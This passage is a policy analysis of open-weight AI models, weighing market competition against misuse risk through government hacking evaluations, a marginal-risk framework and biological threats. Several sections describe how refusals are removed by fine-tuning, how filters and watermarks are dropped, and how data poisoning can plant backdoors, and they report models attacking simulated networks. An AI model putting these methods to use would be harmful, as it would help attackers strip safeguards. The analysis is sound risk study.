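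The chairmen see low Chinese prices as a threat to competition. Mark Montgomery, a security expert quoted by Smalley, says China is using state policy and capital to kill off competitors. Selling below cost to drive out rivals pays off only if the seller can raise prices later. Open weights make raising prices difficult, because American hosts can keep selling access to the published models at roughly the cost of computing, without a Chinese subsidy. But a Chinese developer could keep its next model closed, and American rivals that had given up training would need a lot of time and money to return. The worry is reasonable for future models but much weaker for published ones.

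### Where the profits go

When competition pushes the price of using a model down to the cost of computing, most of the customer's money goes to whoever supplies the computing. Hosts compete hard, so they can't keep much of it. NVIDIA can keep more because it has fewer rivals and every host needs chips. So open weights can take market power from the developers of closed models and leave the main chip supplier better off.

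Open weights also make it easier for other chipmakers to compete with NVIDIA. Groq and Cerebras design their own chips and sell access to open models running on them. Without open weights, each would have to train a good model itself or persuade a closed developer to use its hardware. This lends some support to the claim, in the industry letter NVIDIA signed, that open weights increase competition in chips and cloud services as well as in models.

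In 2025, Atkinson doubted that openness threatens the large companies at all, arguing that "open-source" developers are often part of the same oligopoly or compete for the same advantages of scale and brand. The shift on OpenRouter since then is evidence that openness does pose some threat. But DeepSeek's 46% and the closed models' large share of spending suggest he is right that publishing weights doesn't stop a few developers from dominating.

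Interconnects AI's *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* predicts that people whose work depends on AI will keep paying for the best model, much as many phone buyers pay extra for an iPhone, and that the frontier labs will become an oligopoly like today's cloud companies. The publication makes this prediction even though it generally supports open models. So far the spending figures fit the prediction.

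Free models can also hurt small developers. Suppose a startup spends $50 million training a model and sells 100 trillion tokens before the model goes out of date. It needs $0.50 per million tokens to recover the training cost, plus $0.20 to run the model. If a similar model is available free, other hosts can charge little more than $0.20, and the startup can't sell at $0.70. Publishing its own weights doesn't solve the problem, because other hosts can then undercut it with its own model.

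There is little direct evidence on how many startups open weights have discouraged. Some startups have gained by adapting a free model instead of training their own, as Anysphere did. A government that rewards releases should still expect to make it harder for small developers that don't receive the reward to compete. The effect will be worst if the money goes to companies like Meta, which don't need to earn anything from the model itself.

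### Who can train a model

A reward for publishing weights mostly goes to companies that can already train models, usually after they have finished training. Other companies can then build on the published weights. This lets far more companies offer their own models, but they still depend on the original developer for the next base model.

Published data and pipelines help more than weights do with training itself. A newcomer that has both can skip much of the work of collecting and filtering text and avoid many failed experiments. Experiments are a large expense. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than to the final training of models it released.

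The makers of Apertus relied on public datasets, so they could keep training models if the large companies stopped publishing weights. BgGPT's makers, who started from Google's weights, would have to find another base model.

The cost of training remains a barrier, though. A well-funded startup could raise the roughly $9 million needed to train a model like Apertus 1.0, but frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Nagle and Yue found that every heavily used model in their data, open or closed, came from a company rather than a university, non-profit or individual.

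Established developers can use published data too. Google can study Ai2's data and filters while keeping its own secret, so publishing such material lowers the cost of entry but doesn't necessarily narrow Google's lead. If governments paid for data and pipelines, the result would probably be more mid-sized models from more places. To change who competes at the frontier, a government would have to provide computing power on a very large scale or limit how the leading companies use theirs.

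### The July 2026 letter

Competition became a subject of public debate in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging Washington not to restrict open weights.

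*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft coordinated the letter and that 235 organisations had signed it by 2 August. The letter argues that open weights create competition across the industry, reduce costs and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It doesn't commit its signatories to publishing weights or training data.

Most of the signatories in the later list posted by Microsoft have an obvious commercial interest in cheap models that anyone can run.

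| Type of company | Examples | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | NVIDIA, AMD, Intel | More companies running models means more chip sales |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI | They can sell access to models that others paid to train |
| Companies that use models | DoorDash, Uber, Notion | Lower costs and a better bargaining position with suppliers |
| Developers of open-weight models | Mistral, Arcee AI, Reflection | Fewer restrictions on their products |
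| Developers of mostly closed models | OpenAI, Google | Mixed, since they publish some weights but earn more from closed models |

DoorDash signed the letter even though the House committees had extended their investigation to the company that month. It also had a business interest in opposing restrictions on Chinese models, which could have forced it to replace some of the models it was running.

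OpenAI's signature is the most surprising. Shortly before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend after publication, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Both sell closed models, so supporting the letter went against their interest, but they gave up little by signing. OpenAI, for example, already published some weights, could keep its best models closed, and avoided a fight with NVIDIA and Microsoft, on which it depends for computing. This makes their support weaker evidence that they believed the argument than it would normally be.

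### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a reply that Anthropic published a few days after the letter. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He agreed with the letter that open-weight models widen access, give customers more control and "strengthen competition at least for some use cases". He disagreed mainly about safety.

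Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or foreign armies. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Anthropic has a lot to lose from cheap substitutes. Nagle and Yue estimate that in one week of September 2025, its models earned $2.7 million of the roughly $4.3 million that the ten largest developers took in through OpenRouter. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* also accuses the company of inconsistency, because it had made a similar argument on its own behalf in June, when the US government switched off Anthropic's most powerful model.

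David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, says the extra scrutiny closed labs want for open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from rivals. This criticism applies more to Amodei's proposed chip controls and limits on distillation than to his proposed safety tests. The controls and limits would slow the Chinese labs that publish most of the leading open-weight models, which would reduce the competition Anthropic faces even if its reasons are sincere. Safety tests would protect Anthropic less, because its own models would have to pass them and Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities.

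## How much does open release add to the risk of misuse?

The low prices that attract companies like Airbnb to open-weight models are available to criminals too. The relevant measure for a government is marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. Open models have greatly increased the number of sexual images made of real people without their consent. For hacking, government tests show the added risk growing quickly during 2026, although there is little public evidence of damage so far. For biological weapons, nobody has measured the added risk well.

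### What the developer gives up

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer couldn't have done any of this.

The developer also loses the ability to correct every copy. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases. An April 2025 update made the closed GPT-4o flatter users excessively and sometimes encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

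Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Only one person has to do this for each model, because others can download the result. Separate filters that screen questions and answers are even easier to avoid, since the user can leave them out. Tse and colleagues write that users can also remove any hidden label that marks a picture or text as AI-generated, which makes fakes harder to trace.

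Developers keep some control over an open model when people use it through a hosting company. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out that specialised hosts know which models their customers run, so a developer could work with them to spot abuse. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes so much hardware and expertise.

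That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can rent the model instead. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that a long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The host of a rented model might notice the attacker, but running a large model privately to avoid that costs much more.

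Closed models can be misused too. A request to find the weak points in a program could come from a thief or from the program's author, and Kapoor and colleagues note that the model's developer often can't tell which. So it makes more sense to compare the risk of an open model with that of a closed model that some people can still misuse.

### The six steps of the marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for judging how much risk open models add, and apply them to one kind of misuse at a time. The table shows the steps for two threats: a break-in at a small company and the production of a dangerous virus.

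| Step | Break-in at a small company | Production of a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the threat | A criminal gang uses an AI agent to enter a badly defended network and demands a ransom | A small group with some training uses a model as a scientific adviser |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | High, since gangs already do this with free tools | Low but very uncertain, since much information is public but laboratory skill is scarcer |
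| 3. Existing defences | Software updates, layered security, backups | Controls on dangerous samples, screening of DNA orders, disease surveillance |
| 4. Evidence that open models add risk | Strong in simulations, scarce in real attacks | Unclear |
| 5. Ease of defending against the added risk | Moderate, since AI also helps find flaws but many firms fix them slowly | Hard, since vaccines take a long time to develop and distribute |
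| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Assumes that defenders have equally good models and use them | Assumes that tests on a screen predict success in a laboratory |

The result of the fourth step depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. An open model may add a lot to what a criminal could do with a search engine, less to what he could do with a closed model, and nothing to what he could do with another open model. Assessors have to state which comparison they are making.

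When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework, six had left out or only partly completed at least one step. They then made their own preliminary assessment of two threats. For altered sexual images, they found considerable marginal risk. For tools that automatically find software vulnerabilities, they judged it low, because such tools already existed and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. (Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face.)

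The judgement on vulnerabilities was reasonable in early 2024, but it depended on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models can now attempt a whole attack by themselves, so a new assessment is needed.

Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework can't determine whether a model should be released, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits and can't cover unforeseen dangers. Additionality also affects how much misuse risk a government reward adds. If NVIDIA would have published a model anyway, rewarding the release adds neither risk nor benefit. If the reward persuades a closed lab to publish a much more capable model, the government shares responsibility for any misuse it enables.

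### Small increases can add up

One objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a rule allows any model that raises attackers' chance of success by no more than 5% over the best model already available. If 15 successive releases each raise it by 5%, all of them pass, but the chance more than doubles (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08).

The risk an open release seems to add depends on which model it is compared with. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, in which Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% in October, even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. For attackers, that was a big step up from Kimi K3. But DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, so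 on this test K3.1 Pro was no improvement on what was already available.

If two developers publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference, because the other model was available anyway. Yet the two releases together made a large difference. Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of a year ago, would capture this combined effect. But it would also attribute to a developer risk that others had created, and would not account for any improvement in defences since then.

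A developer can reasonably ask how much its own model adds to the risk of misuse, but a government that plans to reward ten releases should estimate how much all ten would add together, because its programme would encourage all of them.

### Sexual images made without consent

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models. People made fake sexual pictures long before open image models existed, first with Photoshop and then with simpler AI tools. Kapoor and colleagues cite a Telegram bot that had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open models made it much easier for unskilled people to create realistic pictures of a particular person. Many of these models run on a laptop or even a phone, so no hosting company sees what people make.

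In 2025 Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute searched public sites for image models that people had adapted to depict a specific, identifiable person. They found almost 35,000, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times. About 96% of the models depicted women. Many had descriptions that made clear they were meant for making sexual images, though not every download led to one.

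Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have also become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal.

Bengio and colleagues say that such harms are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is still limited. Nobody knows how many of these images people would have made with other tools.

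A closed model with poor safeguards can also cause great harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. But after a public outcry, xAI restricted the feature for everybody at once, which the developer of an open image model could not have done.

Most of the harm from open image models comes from those already public, which would remain available even if the next one were withheld. Releasing another similar model therefore probably adds little risk, even though the total harm is large. Defences have to focus on distribution, for example by taking down adapted models and known harmful images. An open-weight model that only produces text adds little to this problem.

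### What tests show about hacking

OpenAI ran an early test of worst-case misuse before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, assuming a determined attacker would do the same. They then compared it with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI considered below its threshold for high risk in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models, but did not advance the frontier of open models much. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to release the model. The method is still good, but the findings are out of date because open-weight models have since become far more capable.

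The table shows three government tests from 2026.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for flaws in Chrome (July) | GLM-5.2: 21% | Opus 4.8: 38%; GPT-5.5: 41%; Mythos Preview: 57% |
| Attacking the simulated network "The Last Ones" (July) | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 attempts | The two best: 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Attacking the simulated network "Doing Life" (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |

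The first result comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. For each of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, CAISI gave a model the faulty software and the patch, and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could. The score is the share of possible steps towards taking over the program that the model achieved.

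CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI checked, which stated no malicious purpose. CAISI did not remove the model's built-in refusals, so its results show only how easy the model is to misuse by prompting it. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was more demanding in this respect.

For the closed models, CAISI switched off the extra safeguards that ordinary customers encounter. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, and probably overstate how much more help a criminal would get from a closed model than from GLM-5.2.

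The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Attacking it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 was weaker on the 41 Chrome flaws. It never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

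By December, an open-weight model had caught up with one restricted model. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Besides the result in the table, K3.1 Pro completed a harder version of "Doing Life" once and Mythos 5 did not. Neither model completed the most difficult network, though *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models have. There were so few attempts that K3.1 Pro's small lead could easily be luck.

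The result still matters for marginal risk. Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos 5 and monitors and blocks dangerous requests, whereas anyone can download K3.1 Pro. Even without modification, K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42. In spring 2026, a criminal without access to restricted closed models could not have bought this ability.

### Tests are not attacks

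None of these simulated networks had people defending them. "The Last Ones" did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure that a route through the network existed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody has given it initial access. Many small companies have systems like these, but a well-run bank's systems are larger and better defended.

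Evidence of what criminals have done with open models is much scarcer. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks, but it comes from AI companies' own analyses. These companies can see misuse of their own services, like the campaign that Anthropic stopped, but no company has a record when somebody misuses a downloaded model. Even lawful use is hard to follow, as the House Homeland Security Committee found when it tried to trace Chinese open-weight models through the American economy. The shortage of documented attacks with open models is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

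Sceptics have a better argument in the record of closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, collected the public evidence on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. It notes sceptics' objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, yet no catastrophe followed when OpenAI launched it. This suggests that high test scores don't lead directly to catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 is closed, with safeguards and monitoring, so its launch is weak evidence of what happens when anyone can download an equally capable model. The release of K3.1 Pro's weights in November will provide better evidence, although a few weeks is too short to judge.

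### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is older and harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024, by the research organisation RAND and OpenAI, in which people tried to plan a biological attack or answer questions about one. Some had a language model as well as the internet, and others had only the internet. Access to the model made no statistically significant difference in either study. OpenAI's study had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates.

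Somebody with a plan must still succeed in the laboratory. In a later trial, held in summer 2025, the non-profit Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The group with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

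Both results are reassuring about the models of their time, but they don't settle the question for newer models, which are better at reading images, finding mistakes and guiding people through long projects. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would give real help to novices trying to make such weapons. Developers could not rely on those safeguards in an open model of the same ability.

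CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does little to fill the gap. CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the test measured only how readily the model answered and not how useful the answers were, and a confident wrong answer could even set an attacker back.

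For biology, then, the fourth step of the framework has no good answer for current open-weight models. A low probability also doesn't make the risk small, because a single success could kill a very large number of people. A release that raised the yearly chance of an attack with 1 million deaths by one in 100,000 would cost ten lives a year on average. (These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with any confidence.)

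### Does defence keep pace?

Open models also help people who protect computer systems. Tse and colleagues write that defenders can run them on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities and respond to attacks, without depending on a few closed providers. A company may not want to send its unreleased code or the details of a break-in to an outside service. Closed models' restrictions on discussing hacking can also block requests from the company's own security team.

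*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. CAISI found it well behind those models at turning known flaws into working exploits. If both findings hold up, GLM-5.2 helped defenders somewhat more than attackers, although attackers also benefit from discovering vulnerabilities.

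There is good evidence that AI can find and repair software flaws. In a contest run by the US research agency DARPA, which ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. But the teams had credits from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and relied a good deal on closed models, so the contest is stronger evidence for giving defenders strong AI than for publishing weights.

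The main difficulty is that many people are slow to install patches after a flaw is found. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches found that organisations fully fixed about 54% of the known flaws it examined in equipment such as firewalls during the year, and the median fix took 32 days. The security firm Mandiant estimated that attackers needed five days on average to exploit a new flaw in 2023, before AI could do much of that work.

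A patch can even help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. CAISI's Chrome test measures how well models can use this information, since it gives them the patch along with the faulty program. Better open models will probably shorten the five days faster than the 32 days, because they don't remove delays such as a hospital's decision to postpone an update until the weekend.

Large technology companies can probably keep up with attackers who use open models, because they have security teams, can update their software automatically, and often get the best closed models early. But for small firms, local governments and clinics, open models raise the number of capable attackers more than they improve defences, unless a supplier uses the same models to protect them.

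Restricting open models would not eliminate the risk of misuse. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reports that the head start defenders expected from the restricted release of Mythos Preview shrank within weeks because of another closed model, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed the attack on "The Last Ones" in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Open release adds to the risk by removing the safeguards, usually some months later.

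### Amodei's argument about irreversible release

In the reply Anthropic published in July, Amodei argues that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to them, and nobody can withdraw the weights. He rejects the industry letter's assumption that broad access must help defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while he expects a defence to take years even in the best case.

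How much irreversibility costs depends on how long a danger lasts. Suppose there is a chance P that a model turns out, after release, to have a dangerous ability that causes harm of h dollars a month. The developer of a closed model notices and fixes it after a time T₁. With an open model, the harm continues until outside defences catch up, after a time T₂. The expected cost of being unable to withdraw the model is then:

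P · h · (T₂ − T₁)

If P is 10%, h is $50m a month, T₁ is two months and T₂ is 12 months, the result is $50m. If defenders also need only two months, the result is zero. For most software flaws, T₂ might be weeks or months. For a new disease, it could be years, and h could be enormous. The argument is therefore much stronger for biology than for hacking. The compulsory safety tests that Amodei proposes work mainly by reducing P.

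The industry letter, in the copy NVIDIA published, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Its best counterargument is that closed models are dangerous too, because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect and because relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Withdrawing a model can also harm defenders. Martin reports that the June export controls on Mythos required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals. A European security team that had built its defences on the model would have lost access at once, while criminals using an open-weight model would have kept theirs. Axios notes that supporters of open models value them because no single company can decide who uses them.

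This is a strong reply for hacking, where attackers and defenders need similar tools, but a weak one for biology. Even with the best model, a public health agency still has to test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. The letter mentions cybersecurity but not biological weapons.

The two sides are also partly arguing about different proposals. The letter opposes prohibiting open weights, which Amodei doesn't propose. They do disagree about what should trigger a restriction. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests to decide in advance. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a maker can recall its product, but with an open-weight model the evidence would come too late to stop the release. That supports Amodei's position on testing, at least for the most capable models, though it doesn't show how many of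 them would fail.

### What publishing data and pipelines adds

Most of the misuse risk comes from the weights, because they are what an attacker runs. Zingg and colleagues conclude that open data and open pipelines can also make attacks more successful, but that weights help attackers most.

Knowing what a model was trained on can help an attacker find its weak points or guess which private information it may have memorised. This matters most for products built on the model, such as a company's customer service agent. An attacker may also learn from a published pipeline which websites the developer collects text from and which filters it uses. They could then plant harmful text, such as the few hundred documents that can create a backdoor, where it is more likely to end up in the next version's training data.

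Releasing training data and code also lets people train a new model without safety training. But repeating the training of a model like Apertus costs millions of dollars, and the result would be weaker than models a criminal can download for free. A rich government could afford it, but would have its own data and engineers and so would gain little from the release.

Some training material is dangerous in itself. Releasing ordinary web text adds little risk, since people can already find it online. But other developers could use a carefully assembled collection of hacking exercises to teach their own models to hack. Detailed laboratory instructions that a developer obtained privately would pose a similar risk. A developer has good reason to withhold such material even if it publishes everything else.

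Publishing training data can spread harmful material, but it also lets outsiders find it. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford searched LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images that several developers had used to train image models. They identified 3,226 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the collection down and published a cleaned version the following year. Anyone who had downloaded the original still had the links, but outsiders would probably never have found them in a private dataset.

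Zingg and colleagues caution that flaws outsiders find in a model are harder to fix than flaws in open-source software. A programmer can usually fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, but existing quick fixes for models are unreliable, and a robust repair may require retraining. Attackers can exploit the flaw immediately, and it may not be fixed until the next model. Until repairs become easier, open data will be more useful for improving future models than for protecting people who use the current one.

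## Does the answer change if comparable models are released abroad?

Chinese developers publish most of the leading open-weight models, so an American company that wants to publish one can often argue that withholding it would protect nobody. A criminal doesn't care which country the weights came from. The argument is sound under these conditions:

- The foreign model is at least as useful to an attacker, and as cheap and easy to run.
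- People can already download it, or certainly will be able to soon.
- The domestic release doesn't change what foreign developers do next.

If all of this holds, the release adds almost no risk, but it may not add much benefit either, because neither a hospital nor a criminal gains much from having a choice between two interchangeable models. A government has reason to pay for the domestic model only if it differs from the foreign one in a way that helps honest users more than attackers, for example because it resists manipulation better or comes from a supplier those users trust.

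### Two months early or two months late

Suppose that once anyone can download models of a certain ability, misuse costs $30m a month until defences catch up, which takes 24 months. (All the figures are invented.) An American developer publishes such a model at time A and a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent at time C, both measured in months. The harm that the American release adds is:

$30m × (C − A) if A comes before C, and otherwise zero

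| American release | Added exposure | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before the Chinese one | 2 months | $60m |
| Two months after it | None | About $0 |
| Two months before the expected Chinese one, with a 20% chance that it never comes | 6.4 months on average | $192m |
| Two months after, but it brings the next, more dangerous Chinese model forward by a month | 1 month of the next model, at $50m a month | $50m |

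The top two rows show the argument in its simplest form. In the third row, the American model has an 80% chance of adding two months of exposure and a 20% chance of adding the full 24 months because the foreign model never arrives. This 20% chance more than triples the expected harm. The last row shows that a release can do harm even after its foreign equivalent is out, if it speeds up a rival.

### How far open models trail closed ones

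Most published measurements compare open models with closed ones, not American open models with Chinese ones. They are still useful here because they show how far ahead of foreign open models a closed lab's best model would be if a government persuaded the lab to release it.

To estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones, testers usually score an open model, find an earlier closed model that did about as well, and count the months between their releases. In July 2026 UK AISI did this with 70 short hacking exercises, ranging from some suited to a data analyst to eight that require a decade of security experience. Each model got five attempts at each exercise. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated company network "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The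 institute therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

The institute considers the network result weaker evidence, because it has far fewer networks than exercises. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The US agency CAISI, part of NIST, rates models' general ability on a common scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026). If one model solves 80% of a set of tasks (odds of 4 to 1), a model 400 points lower solves about 29% (odds of 0.4 to 1). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that model about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. NIST's later assessment of GLM-5.2 found it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier.

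Estimates differ on how far Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lags behind the American frontier in hacking. CAISI's combined results put the lag at about four months, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag, using an index that Epoch AI compiles from many hacking benchmarks.

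| Estimate | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| NIST, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Other general estimates are similar or a little shorter. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on other organisations' data, and Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report gives two to five.

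A benchmark can make the gap look too small when several models score close to the maximum. Epoch AI notes that this initially hid how much better Anthropic's Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

The past lag between closed and open models also doesn't guarantee how long the next one will be. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag, but it has shortened on UK AISI's tests. In July the institute warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Open models did so fairly quickly. In Anthropic's own tests, as EconoTimes reports them, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410.

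If a lab published the best closed model today, that model would therefore probably be about four to eight months ahead of the open alternatives. With a six-month lead, the harm in the invented example would be $180m. So the existence of Chinese models is a weak defence of a reward that leads OpenAI or Anthropic to publish its best model. It is a much better defence of paying a startup to build a model about as capable as a Kimi model that people already have.

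### Models that only look equivalent

Models that perform equally on one test can differ widely on another. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on UK AISI's short exercises, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a leading model for hacking when it came out. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on the Chrome exploit test, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2, which came out only weeks earlier. A developer who justified releasing a K3-level model by pointing to GLM-5.2 would have been wrong about at least that ability.

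A domestic model that only equals a foreign one on every test can still add risk if it is much cheaper or runs on ordinary hardware. On exercises that both models solved every time, UK AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per exercise and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A criminal gang with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

For biological weapons, the claim that China already has a comparable model is little more than a guess. UK AISI says its results for hacking don't apply to other abilities, and researchers still lack good measurements of models' biological abilities.

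### A cap at the Chinese level

The US government could turn the argument into a rule by capping American open releases at the level of the best Chinese open model. A stronger American model would have to stay closed until a Chinese lab released its equal. In the invented example, this would eliminate the $60m of harm from releasing first.

The government would have to decide which ability to cap. GLM-5.2 matched a December model overall but a February model on short hacking exercises. A single cap on general ability could allow the release of an American model that was worse than GLM-5.2 at most things but much better at designing viruses. Separate caps for hacking and biology would be safer, but the biology cap would need tests that don't yet exist.

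Testing also takes time. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about five weeks after Z.ai launched the model. A delay like that is tolerable for safety, since it errs on the side of caution, but an American startup that must wait for results before releasing its model may lose customers to the Chinese one.

Oddly, a cap would give Beijing control over which models American developers could release. A reckless Chinese release would permit equally reckless American ones, and if Chinese labs stopped publishing, the cap would stay where it was, however harmless the next American model was. A cap would also work against a programme like Hedlin's, which would pay American developers to reach the frontier with open models.

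The White House has so far taken a looser approach. Its voluntary review of advanced models covers only closed ones, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the review has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models. This would still leave out Chinese models, because the review relies on developers' cooperation. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the review "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

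Some officials would rather restrict the Chinese models themselves. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that parts of the administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, and that Kimi's rise revived the effort. A ban would strengthen the case for releasing a domestic model, because American businesses would lose lawful access to Chinese models and so gain more from a domestic one. It would not increase the risk added by that release, since criminals would still have their copies of the Chinese models.

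### Will Chinese developers keep publishing?

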